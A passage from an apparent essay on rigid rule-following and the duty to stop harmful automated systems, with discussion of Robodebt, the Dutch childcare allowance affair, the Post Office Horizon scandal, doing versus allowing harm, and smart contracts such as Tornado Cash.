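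In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why following any rule to the letter can defeat its purpose. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because they annoy diners. The rule refers to dogs rather than annoyance because dogs are easier to recognize. It is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its purpose does not, such as a well-behaved guide dog. It is also under-inclusive, because it lets in a screaming toddler. If the staff asked at every table whether a particular dog was annoying anyone, they would avoid excluding harmless dogs, but the ban would then be only advice. For Schauer, following a rule means applying it in at least some cases where doing so does not serve its purpose.

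Whether a rule serves its purpose matters more when people can't avoid the rule. Investors in The DAO and traders on an exchange chose to take part. People who need welfare benefits have to accept whatever system the government uses, so nobody can defend the system's mistakes by saying that recipients agreed to them.

### Trucks, sleepers and bending rulers

Aristotle's answer in the *Nicomachean Ethics* was equity, which he called "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality." A lawmaker has to speak in general terms and can't foresee every case. When a case falls outside what the lawmaker had in mind, Aristotle thought a judge should decide it as the lawmaker would have done if present. He compared equity to a lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

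Anyone who can bend a rule to fit a case can also bend it to get the result they want. England's Court of Chancery, which softened the harsh results of the ordinary courts, had this problem. Mitchell writes that its decisions looked "squishy, arbitrary, and corruption-prone" compared with the stricter law of those courts.

In 1958, two legal philosophers argued about how often judges need to consider a rule's purpose. H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but the word doesn't settle whether roller skates or a toy car count, so an official has to choose. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and he thought officials can usually just apply the rule in the core cases.

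Lon Fuller argued that even a clearly worded rule has to be read in light of its purpose. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and some veterans want to mount a working army truck there on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, a policeman finds a passenger dozing upright while he waits for a delayed train, and another man who has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the passenger has broken the rule as written, but the rule was presumably aimed at the man with the pillow.

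Schauer replied that Fuller had found absurd results, not unclear words. The truck is a vehicle, and the passenger was asleep. Officials can decide to avoid an absurd result, but they shouldn't pretend the rule meant something else all along. Schauer seems right about the words, but Fuller's examples matter more to an official deciding whether to intervene, because she already knows what the rule says and still has to decide whether to arrest the passenger.

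### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart was a utilitarian, who judged actions by how much good they do. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he considered people who keep a rule because it generally has good results. He thought that if they are certain that breaking it this once would do more good, even after counting the effect on everyone's trust in the rule, then keeping it turns the rule into "a sort of idol." He called this rule worship.

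Rule utilitarians answer that people can seldom be certain that breaking a rule will do more good. They judge rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them, and judge actions by whether they follow the best rules. Suppose officials apply a rule to 1,000 families and it gives the wrong result for 50. If officials may depart from the rule whenever they think best, they might correct 40 of those results but get 60 others wrong that the rule would have got right. That leaves 70 mistakes instead of 50, so the families are better off with officials who follow a rule they know to be imperfect.

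The numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. If the officials may depart from the rule only to prevent an obvious disaster, they might correct 20 results and spoil 2, which leaves 32 mistakes. Brad Hooker's version of rule utilitarianism, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), includes such an exception. Critics had objected that if the best rule contains every exception that would do good, it amounts to telling people to do whatever is best, which would prove Smart right. Hooker replied that people can learn only a limited number of exceptions and can't be trusted with all of them. An exception for preventing disaster is simple and important enough to include. Rule utilitarianism therefore gives good reasons to follow rules in ordinary cases, but it doesn't support leaving a program running while it ruins people.

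Schauer defended rules differently, as a way of allocating power. A clerk in a benefits office may be right that a rule fails to serve its purpose in a particular case. But the legislature can't give discretion only to the clerks who would use it well, so it may reasonably decide to give it to none of them. A clerk who accepts this can apply the rule while thinking the result is wrong.

This is a respectable reason for the clerk to leave a bad result alone. However, it depends on somebody above her being able to correct the result, and it is no reason for that person to leave it alone. It also gives power to the legislature, not to whoever wrote the office's software, so if the software differs from the statute, a clerk who defers to the software lets a programmer overrule the legislature.

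### Where the doubtful cases go

Suppose the town replaces its park keeper with an automatic barrier. The programmer has to define "vehicle", and she chooses anything on wheels that weighs more than 50 kilograms. This leaves no doubtful cases, because every object either meets the condition or doesn't. The barrier therefore stays down when an ambulance comes for a man who has had a heart attack.

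When an automated barrier enforces a park's ban on vehicles, its programmer has already decided what counts as a vehicle, months earlier and perhaps without noticing. Hildebrandt (2020) writes in *Code-Driven Law* that putting law into code can "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke". Normally a legislature passes a law, officials apply it and courts interpret it, so each has a chance to catch the others' mistakes. Hildebrandt also values vague legal terms such as "reasonable", because people can dispute how an official has read them. A driver can dispute a park keeper's reading of the sign, but the barrier offers no way to do this.

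Philip Sales, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, saw this as the problem Aristotle had identified. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (Sales, 2021), which grew out of his concerns about public services, borrows an example from the writer Richard Susskind. Someone playing Patience with real cards can break a rule or try out a new one, but the computer version doesn't allow illegal moves. Judges can adjust a law slightly as they apply it to new cases, and over time this changes the law. No one can adjust a program this way while it runs, so Sales wanted people to examine it before anyone used it and to review its decisions afterwards.

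There is also a good case for automation. The law professor Cary Coglianese thinks it could achieve much of the purpose of administrative law, which is largely to control the discretion of officials, who may be lazy, biased or corrupt. In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2023) argues that well-designed systems can prevent the "slippage and shirking" that occur when thousands of officials carry out a national program. Designers also have to specify the goal precisely, which may push legislatures to be clearer about what they want. This fits well with Schauer's defence of rules, since a program has no views of its own to put ahead of the legislature's.

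But Coglianese adds the condition that the people who design and oversee the system must keep it within the law. They may fail to do so, and even a system that stays within the law can do harm if the law is too harsh or people feed the system false information. Government programs in the Netherlands, Australia and Britain went wrong in these different ways, and in each country people could have stopped the harm years before anyone did.

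### A harsh rule in the Netherlands

Dutch parents can claim an allowance that covers much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, and parents pay the rest. For years the authority held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their entire share were entitled to nothing, and it reclaimed the whole year's allowance.

Suppose a year of care costs €10,000, of which the state pays €9,000, and a mother has proof of paying only €800 of her €1,000 share. Together with the state's contribution, that accounts for 98% of the cost. If the authority reduced her allowance in proportion, she would have to repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have had to repay the full €9,000.

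Software helped choose which parents officials investigated. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud and gave higher scores to people who weren't Dutch citizens. Officials then checked the high-scoring applications by hand, often without telling parents what they had supposedly done wrong.

In 2012 Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a demand to repay more than €100,000 in allowances going back to 2008. She told Politico ten years later that she had thought it was a mistake, but the dispute took up nine years of her life.

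Several people could have ended this much sooner. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her managers that it had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but they didn't follow her advice. That August, the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of about 230 of these families and also recommended compensation. The judges of the Council of State, who hear final appeals in benefit cases, had the power to reject the all-or-nothing approach, but they accepted it until October 2019, when they ruled that the law allowed the authority to take proportion into account.

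In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned a month later. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again. The government promised victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the government had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims.

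The €100,000 demands came from the all-or-nothing rule, which officials could have applied by hand, though the affair is often described as a scandal about algorithms. The use of nationality was a serious wrong in itself, but better testing of the software would not have helped Leysner, because a faultless program would have produced the same demands. She needed officials to correct the rule where it failed in her case, which Aristotle called equity.

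Defenders of strict rules can point out that politicians wanted to be tough on benefit fraud, and that an official who quietly excused some parents would have been replacing parliament's policy with her own. This is a fair defence of a junior official, but a poor one of the ministers, who could have proposed a change in the law, and of the judges, who eventually found that they could be more lenient without one.

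### A program that misstated the law in Australia

The Australian scheme known as "Robodebt", which the government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used a program that was less generous than the law. Under Australia's Social Security Act, people's benefits depend on what they actually earn in each fortnight. The program took a person's income for the whole year from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. It then compared this average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to explain the difference, and if they couldn't, it demanded money.

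Suppose a student is out of work from July to December and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. In January she finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$26,000 by the end of June. Her earnings for the year average A$1,000 a fortnight. If that average is high enough to disqualify someone from the benefit, the program will treat all 13 payments as overpayments and calculate a debt of A$6,500, even though she reported every dollar correctly and owes nothing.

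The calculation works for someone on a steady wage who claims all year. But many people on benefits have irregular casual or part-time work, and the Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford noticed the problem in 2017. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

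Deanna Amato's case shows how far off the figures could be. The department claimed that she owed A$2,754, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*. It had sent her eight letters about the debt, but she had moved house and, because she no longer received benefits, had no duty to give it her new address. She learned of the debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, as Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reports. After she went to court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, the welfare agency, Centrelink, used its powers for the first time to contact her former employer and her bank, and found that she had been overpaid A$1.48.

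The government conceded the case in November 2019, just before the hearing. It accepted that the debt, the 10% penalty it had added and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, including Amato. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Before the scheme, staff investigated around 20,000 suspected overpayments a year, while the automated system could send about that many notices in a week. Some of the debts dated from 2010, so people had to find payslips they'd had no reason to keep.

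#### The chances to stop it

The government had many opportunities to stop the scheme, including one before it began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager in the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled officials who were helping to prepare the proposal.

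By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined it. Supporters of human intervention would want roughly this response, a pause and an independent review. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it.

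The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Honest answers might not have changed the outcome, but an ombudsman given false ones is unlikely to reach the right conclusion. Pausing a program does little good if the people deciding whether to restart it don't learn what is wrong with it.

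Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The government gave up averaging only after the Solicitor-General, its chief legal adviser on such questions, advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) concludes that the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, two and a half years earlier.

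#### Mistake or misconduct

When Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that senior people had known the scheme was unlawful. He thought a blunder was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later uncovered evidence that made a blunder harder to believe, and victims added a claim that officials had deliberately or recklessly abused their powers.

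The anti-corruption findings support a position between the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because a criminal court couldn't use their key admissions to the investigation.

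The government has refunded the money it collected and canceled the remaining debts. In 2020 it agreed to pay another A$112 million, including legal costs. In June 2026 Jonathan Beach, another judge of the same court, replaced that settlement with one that adds A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the government had pursued. About 125,000 people will share the money, and the government expects to pay them before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

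Robodebt's software ran as its designers intended. If an automated system's result should stand whenever the system follows its code, Amato owed A$2,754. But the Act set the rule for her benefits, and under the Act she owed A$1.48. So even someone Smart would accuse of rule worship should have wanted the program stopped, because it was breaking the Act's rule. Arguments for following rules strictly count against Robodebt, although they might have supported the Dutch all-or-nothing approach.

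### False accounts at the British Post Office

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and were responsible for cash that went missing through their own carelessness or error, which was a reasonable rule. Horizon added up each branch's transactions to calculate how much cash should be there. Most of the arithmetic was right, but some of the transactions had never happened. If a subpostmaster counted less cash than Horizon had calculated, the Post Office usually expected her to pay the difference.

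A fault in Horizon that came to light in 2015 could create a shortfall when no money was missing. A subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen didn't respond when she pressed the key, so she tried again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times and correctly added the entries up to £32,000, but three of them were false, which left £24,000 unaccounted for.

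Lee Castleton took over a branch in Bridlington in 2003. Horizon began to show shortfalls the following January, and he called the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. Castleton couldn't afford a lawyer, so he defended himself, telling the court that the losses weren't real. The judge held in 2007 that because Castleton had signed the accounts, it was up to him to prove them wrong. To do that, he would have needed technical records that Fujitsu held and the expertise to interpret them. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him.

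Criminal courts put defendants in a similar position. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a machine works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. The presumption is sensible for a speedometer, which a driver can check against another one, but much less so for a national accounting system whose faults only the supplier can see.

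Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Thousands of others covered shortfalls with their own money.

Fujitsu's engineers knew about some of the faults from the early years and could have told the courts. In July 2013, the barrister Simon Clarke clearly warned the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs and failed to disclose them. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting people, but it didn't tell those it had already convicted what Clarke had found. This protected future defendants but left the existing convictions in place, much as a pause protects Ben's waiting customers but does nothing for Ana.

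More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and in 2019 the judge Peter Fraser ruled that its Horizon system had contained many bugs that could cause false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to "maintaining that the earth is flat." The Court of Appeal overturned 39 subpostmasters' convictions in April 2021. Parliament passed a law in May 2024 that overturned most of the rest, because dealing with them one at a time would have taken years.

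In July 2025 Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry into Horizon, published the first volume of its report. He found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon's false shortfalls, and he criticized delays in compensating victims. By June 2025 the government had awarded more than £1 billion to over 7,000 people.

Horizon also shows why a principle that suits a blockchain may not suit other records. If Ethereum's record puts 10 ether in Ana's account, then for the network's purposes she has 10 ether, because the currency exists only in the record. Participants can therefore agree to treat that record as final. Horizon recorded cash in a drawer, and no agreement could make its record true if the drawer held a different amount. Many smart contracts depend on both kinds of record. The escrow program moves ether based on a delivery company's report of what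 happened to a parcel, and that report may be wrong.

### Whose reading of the law counts

When officials use a program to apply a law, its output is an interpretation of that law. The interpretation may be a good one, but running the program doesn't make it correct. Hildebrandt points out that under the rule of law, courts have the last word on what a law means, rather than the legislature or the government. If a government could settle the meaning of a statute by writing software, it would take that power from the courts without a vote.

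Courts can be slow and mistaken too. The judges of the Dutch Council of State took years to abandon a reading that ruined families, and the judge in Castleton's case trusted figures he shouldn't have. Their authority is tolerable because people can argue with them in public, and they or other judges can later decide differently. Someone who says an automated result must stand because the code produced it is asking for more deference to code than courts receive.

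None of these failures required a computer, since clerks can also divide by 26 and bookkeepers can enter the same payment twice. Automation differs partly in scale. A clerk who misunderstands the Act gets her own cases wrong, but a colleague may get the same question right, which gives someone a reason to ask why they disagree. Every Robodebt demand based on averaging contained the same mistake. But a uniform mistake is easier to correct once somebody admits it. The Australian government could identify the debts based on averaging and cancel them together, which would have been much harder if thousands of clerks had made 433,000 different mistakes.

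Uniformity also makes a program easy to test. Coglianese compares automated systems to the thermometer of an inspector who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature. She needn't explain how the thermometer works, but she should be able to show that it is accurate. He suggests that agencies compare a new system's results with those of the process it replaces. For Robodebt, officials could have taken a few hundred people whose payslips they already had and compared their actual fortnightly earnings with the averages. The test would have taken little time and shown that the method couldn't establish what many of them owed.

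Such a test wouldn't have exposed the Dutch problem, since the old process and the new one would have applied the same harsh rule. To catch such a problem, somebody has to look at individual people and have the authority to help them. Coglianese worries that an automated government will lack empathy and wants people to be able to speak to a human. But Castleton spoke to people on the helpline 91 times, and they couldn't set aside the figure on the screen.

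Sales asks for ways to challenge individual decisions without losing the efficiency that makes automation attractive. Checking every case by hand may cost too much for routine payments, as governments often object, but Robodebt's operators needed to check only the cases in which they were about to take someone's money based on an average. Centrelink already had the power to ask Amato's employer what it had paid her. It used that power after she sued, but could have used it before taking her tax refund.

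## Whether leaving a harmful system running is itself wrong

Robodebt's officials sent the demands and took the refunds, so they could hardly call themselves onlookers. The escrow developer, however, could say that the program is taking the customers' money and she is only letting it happen. Since letting harm happen is less serious than causing it, she might conclude that she may leave the program alone.

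Even if allowing harm is less serious than doing it, it doesn't follow that allowing it is permissible. Shoplifting is less serious than burglary, but it is still wrong. The difference may still affect how much someone must give up to prevent the harm. Whether the developer is only allowing the harm depends partly on what she did before Monday.

### Doing harm and allowing it

The British philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by a person's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. Someone who pushes a boulder down a hill starts the sequence, and someone who shoves it again when it gets stuck keeps the sequence going. For Foot, both do harm. Someone who kicks away a log that would have stopped the boulder, or who just watches it roll, allows harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that Foot connected this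 distinction with two kinds of rights. Doing harm violates a right against interference, while allowing it violates at most a right to help, and interfering with people usually needs more justification than not helping them.

Most people's reactions to examples support her. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a driver taking five people to hospital for antivenom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches their town. One healthy person is blocking the road, and the five will die unless the driver runs that person over. Hardly anyone thinks he may do so.

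The American philosopher Warren Quinn offered a reason for this. If others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he lost, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why rights against interference should take priority over some other set of rights. Fiona Woollard answers that a person's body and belongings are hers only if others may not damage them and she need not always use them for other people's benefit. On that view, the freedom to let harm happen protects people from having to hand over their time, money and bodies to strangers. The escrow developer can pause the program with one signature, so in her case the freedom protects very little.

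James Rachels denied that the distinction between killing and letting die matters in itself. He compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Shelly Kagan replied that a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another. Quinn gave a reply that is more useful here, that the distinction affects how strong a reason someone needs, and that without a good enough reason, letting a person die can be as bad as killing. He compared this to the police, who may enter a home for reasons that would not excuse a neighbor, though an unjustified break-in by police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbor.

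If Quinn is right, the developer needs less reason to leave the program running than she would need to take the money herself, but she still needs one. Jonathan Bennett, who rejected the moral distinction, thought it appealed to people because killing is usually easy to avoid, while saving someone is often hard. That doesn't help her either, since pausing the program is easy. Bennett also thought people confuse failing to prevent something with having "nothing to do with it". If the developer reads about Ben on Monday and leaves the program running, she does have something to do with Tuesday's payments, because she has decided to let them go ahead.

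### The passenger on Quinn's train

Quinn also thought that a person can do harm through a machine by not stopping it. Suppose you are on a train, hurrying to save drowning people, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you don't, because you want to reach the people who are drowning. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, because you let the train continue to serve your purpose. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded another passenger stopping it, Quinn thought you would only have let the person die.

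A developer who keeps the escrow program running because she earns a commission on each payment is in much the same position as the passenger who wants to arrive. A developer who leaves it running because she is looking after a sick child, and would be glad if a colleague paused it, only allows the harm. A developer who leaves it running because she believes that code is law is harder to classify. She earns nothing from Ben, but she wants the program to carry out its instructions and might object if her colleague paused it, as Ethereum Classic's supporters objected to the proposed freeze. Under Quinn's test, the more firmly she believes that the program should run as written, the harder it is for her to call herself a bystander.

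### The person who deployed the program

Not everyone accepts Quinn's view of the train, but the developer has a more ordinary connection with the harm if she also wrote and released the program. In a similar case that philosophers have discussed, someone poisons a teapot in the morning and has until the afternoon to warn the person who will drink from it. If she keeps quiet, she lets her earlier act become a killing, even though she isn't poisoning anyone at that moment.

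Nathan Hanna thinks that failing to stop a harm one has set in motion falls between doing harm and merely allowing it. If a woman who has poisoned a pot of tea can either warn her one victim or save five strangers from drowning, she must warn the victim, although someone with no part in either danger should save the five. But if an unconscious man is lying across the only road to the teapot, she may not drive over him, even to save five people who are about to drink from it. Her duty to her victims is therefore stronger than a stranger's, but it doesn't entitle her to harm someone else.

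The escrow developer is less to blame than the poisoner because she made a mistake and the poisoner meant to kill. But she still has to act, just as a cook who discovers that she has accidentally put rat poison in the soup has to warn the diners. If the developer has time only to pause her own program or to help stop a somewhat larger theft from someone else's, she should pause her own. But she may not drain an unrelated account to repay Ana.

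Ingmar Persson objects that it is self-indulgent to care more about harm one causes oneself than about the same harm from other sources. He has a point when the numbers are very unequal, since someone who let fifty people drown to keep her own record clean would have her priorities wrong. But the developer also has reasons unrelated to her record to care particularly about harm from her program. She probably understands the program better than anyone else, she holds the key, and people deposited money because she offered them somewhere to put it.

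### The operator who processes the payments

Unlike a boulder rolling downhill, a program on Ethereum does nothing until someone sends it a transaction and a validator, one of the operators who propose blocks, includes that transaction in a block. So it is misleading to describe a validator who includes it as leaving the program alone. In Foot's terms, she looks more like someone keeping the sequence of events going than someone watching it.

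She may reply that if she left the payment out, the next validator would include it seconds later. Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death, answers this well. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, a colleague would have done the same thing at the same time, but Franz still killed the prisoner. Having a replacement doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it, though it does mean that refusing may achieve little, which matters when refusing has drawbacks of its own.

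The validator has a better excuse if she doesn't know what she is processing. Her software normally selects transactions automatically, and nothing in Ben's payment shows that he shipped no parcels. A postal worker who delivers a blackmailer's letter also contributes to the crime, but few people would want postal workers to open the mail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard thinks that whether designers and users of machines are doing something or merely allowing it depends partly on conventions that people have yet to establish. A convention that validators process valid transactions without investigating them would be reasonable, given the power they would gain by judging each one. But that convention would be a poor excuse for a validator who has read the developer's warning, recognizes Ben's payment and accepts a large fee to put it first.

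### The developers who maintain the network

The people who maintain Ethereum's own software didn't write the escrow program and don't have to process its payments. If they owe Ana anything, it is mainly because of their role. Roles can create strong duties to help, which is why a parent who lets a child starve can't excuse herself by saying she only allowed it.

In a bitcoin case, English judges considered whether network developers have such a role. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, said that hackers had deleted its keys to bitcoin worth $4.5 billion. It wanted the developers to write a patch to restore its control. Taylor Wessing's *Bitcoin developers do not have a duty to assist owners* (2022) reports that Tulip called writing the patch relatively straightforward, but the developers disagreed. Tulip argued that the developers were fiduciaries,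 people such as trustees and company directors who must put the interests of those relying on them ahead of their own.

The High Court dismissed the claim in 2022, but the Court of Appeal revived it. In *Tulip v Van der Laan*, the judge Colin Birss (2023) thought there was a realistic argument that developers "who look after bitcoin" owe duties to its owners. According to *Tulip Trading Ltd v Van Der Laan & Others* (2023), a legal briefing on the judgment, he added that these duties might include introducing code to move an owner's bitcoin to safety. Developers would then have a legal duty to intervene, which is the opposite of what defenders of "code is law" want. But Wiggin's *English Court of Appeal unanimously find there is a serious issue* emphasizes that the court found only that the question deserved a trial, not that the duty exists.

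Much depended on who controls bitcoin. EIP's *Is owning cryptocurrency like owning shares in a company* quotes Birss as saying there is much to be said for Tulip's position if bitcoin's decentralized governance is "a myth". If a few developers effectively decide what everyone's software does, they resemble directors, and owners have little choice but to rely on them. Developers are closer to people who draft proposals if thousands of operators can reject an update. A developer might therefore resemble a director in one network but not in another, even with the same job title.

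Wright's later history shows why such a duty would need limits. In 2024, in a related case, the High Court found that his long-standing claim to have invented bitcoin was false and that he had forged documents to support it. If developers had to restore coins to anyone who reported losing the keys, they would have to judge such claims themselves, with billions of dollars at stake. They could reasonably insist that a court first decide who owns the coins, as BSV's recovery procedure requires.

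A duty to carry out court orders would do little to help the ninety-nine customers this week. Network developers would have a much stronger duty if the fault were in their own software, because they would have created the danger.

### A passer-by and a red button

Someone with no key to the escrow program and no role in it might read its public code and notice the mistake. She created none of the danger, and nobody relies on her, but she could email the developer in two minutes. Rescue would have been even easier in the case of a death in an American subway station.

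Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old father of two, fell near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothes, and his shirt tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes surveillance video in which riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Most used a staircase next to the escalator. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

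None of those riders pushed him, and American law generally doesn't require strangers to rescue one another. The main exceptions are people who created the danger and those with a special relationship to the victim, such as a railway and its passengers. But a rider who understood what was happening and walked on did something seriously wrong. Pressing the emergency stop button would have taken a second. A sudden stop can throw other riders off balance, but that risk was small compared with leaving a man to choke.

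It is less clear how many of them understood. Braddish, in *Escalator accident*, describes one man who appears to watch briefly before turning away, but the video doesn't show whether he thought McCluskey was dying or drunk. The two who pulled at McCluskey evidently wanted to help and didn't think of the button. Bystanders also aren't usually so passive. Perez cites a study of surveillance footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

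A visible button that anyone was allowed to press was therefore not enough. No rider had the job of watching for accidents, and each could assume that somebody else would deal with this one. Smart contract operators have also been slow to use their emergency pauses, although far fewer people share that responsibility.

People can learn to stop a dangerous escalator. Boston's transit authority began a campaign reminding riders to press the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider ahead pressed the button and the victim suffered a hand injury. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a June accident in that neighboring city in which passers-by pressed the stop button and the trapped person escaped unhurt.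 These are only two cases, and the publicity about McCluskey's death may have taught riders as much as the campaign did. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

A passer-by has less of a duty to stop a machine when stopping it is dangerous. Cutting the power to an oil refinery can cause an explosion, so American law leaves emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge order one. Most strangers who find a bug in a smart contract are like the employee who can only recommend a shutdown. They should tell whoever can shut the contract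 down, not withdraw everyone's money for safekeeping. The volunteers who drained The DAO had a better excuse than most, because the theft was already under way and nobody had the power to shut the contract down.

### Throwing away the key

Suppose the escrow developer had destroyed her pause key before the first customer arrived. Nobody could then blame her on Monday for failing to use it, but she would still be responsible for what followed because she had decided to build a system that nobody could stop. People would likewise blame a driver for removing her brakes at the top of a hill, even though she had no way to stop at the bottom.

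It also matters when she destroys the key. If she does it on Monday evening, knowing about Ben, she takes away the customers' last protection. Under Foot's account this is still only allowing harm, since she removes an obstacle and starts nothing new. Jeff McMahan's example makes that hard to accept in every case. A firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the jumper's enemy snatches it away. Most people would say that the enemy killed the jumper. McMahan treats withdrawing one's own help before it has taken effect as less serious, and destroying the key might count as that. Even so, it is worse than refusing to use the key, because she can no longer change her mind on Tuesday.

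Tornado Cash, the privacy service on Ethereum, is the best-known example of developers giving up control. Users deposit cryptocurrency in a common pool and later withdraw it to a different account, so outsiders can't easily link the deposit to the withdrawal. This protects people who don't want strangers to see their salaries or donations, but North Korean hackers also used it to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use, and six users sued.

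The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on 26 November 2024. Don Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* depended on whether the pools were "property", which the Treasury had the power to block. He noted, in a passage reproduced by the technology writer Molly White, that more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a ceremony to permanently remove anyone's ability to change or control the code. Nobody could exclude anyone else from the pools, so he concluded that nobody could own them. Ownership "at least requires some dominion", he wrote in a line quoted by the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation. He also observed that the sanctions didn't stop the North Koreans from retrieving their money.

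The court interpreted one word in a statute, though the ruling is sometimes treated as a victory for code over law. It did not decide whether the people who released the pools had acted responsibly, and someone can be at fault for a program that nobody owns. The reasoning also depends on the pools being completely beyond anyone's control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* contrasts them with programs that developers can upgrade, and notes that a program released without an upgrade mechanism can never acquire one. The ruling therefore gives a developer who fears sanctions a reason to give up control of her program permanently, even when her users would be safer if she kept it.

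In 2023 federal prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a founder of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm's lawyers argued that he couldn't control the mixer's pools. Prosecutors focused on what the founders still controlled, including the website many people used to access the service, and on the money they hoped to make from it. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the unlicensed-business charge, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. He has contested the conviction.

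The jury's verdict doesn't establish that publishing unstoppable code is a crime. Someone who publishes a program and has no further involvement has a good argument that she is like a locksmith who writes a manual, and shouldn't answer for every burglar who reads it. If she also runs the website and hopes to profit from the traffic, she is still involved, and she can stop running the website even if she can't control the pools. That might not stop determined criminals, but as with Franz, the fact that harm would continue without her doesn't show that she has no part in it.

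A developer can have good reasons to give up control. A key to a privacy service is valuable to thieves and to governments that want to identify dissidents, and users may not believe a promise to leave the program alone unless the developer can't break it. This is the strongest case for non-intervention, because a developer without a key isn't standing by when she could help. But she has to justify giving up the key in advance, taking into account the harms that nobody will be able to correct. She should test the program more thoroughly than one she could pause, and perhaps keep the key for a trial period before destroying it.

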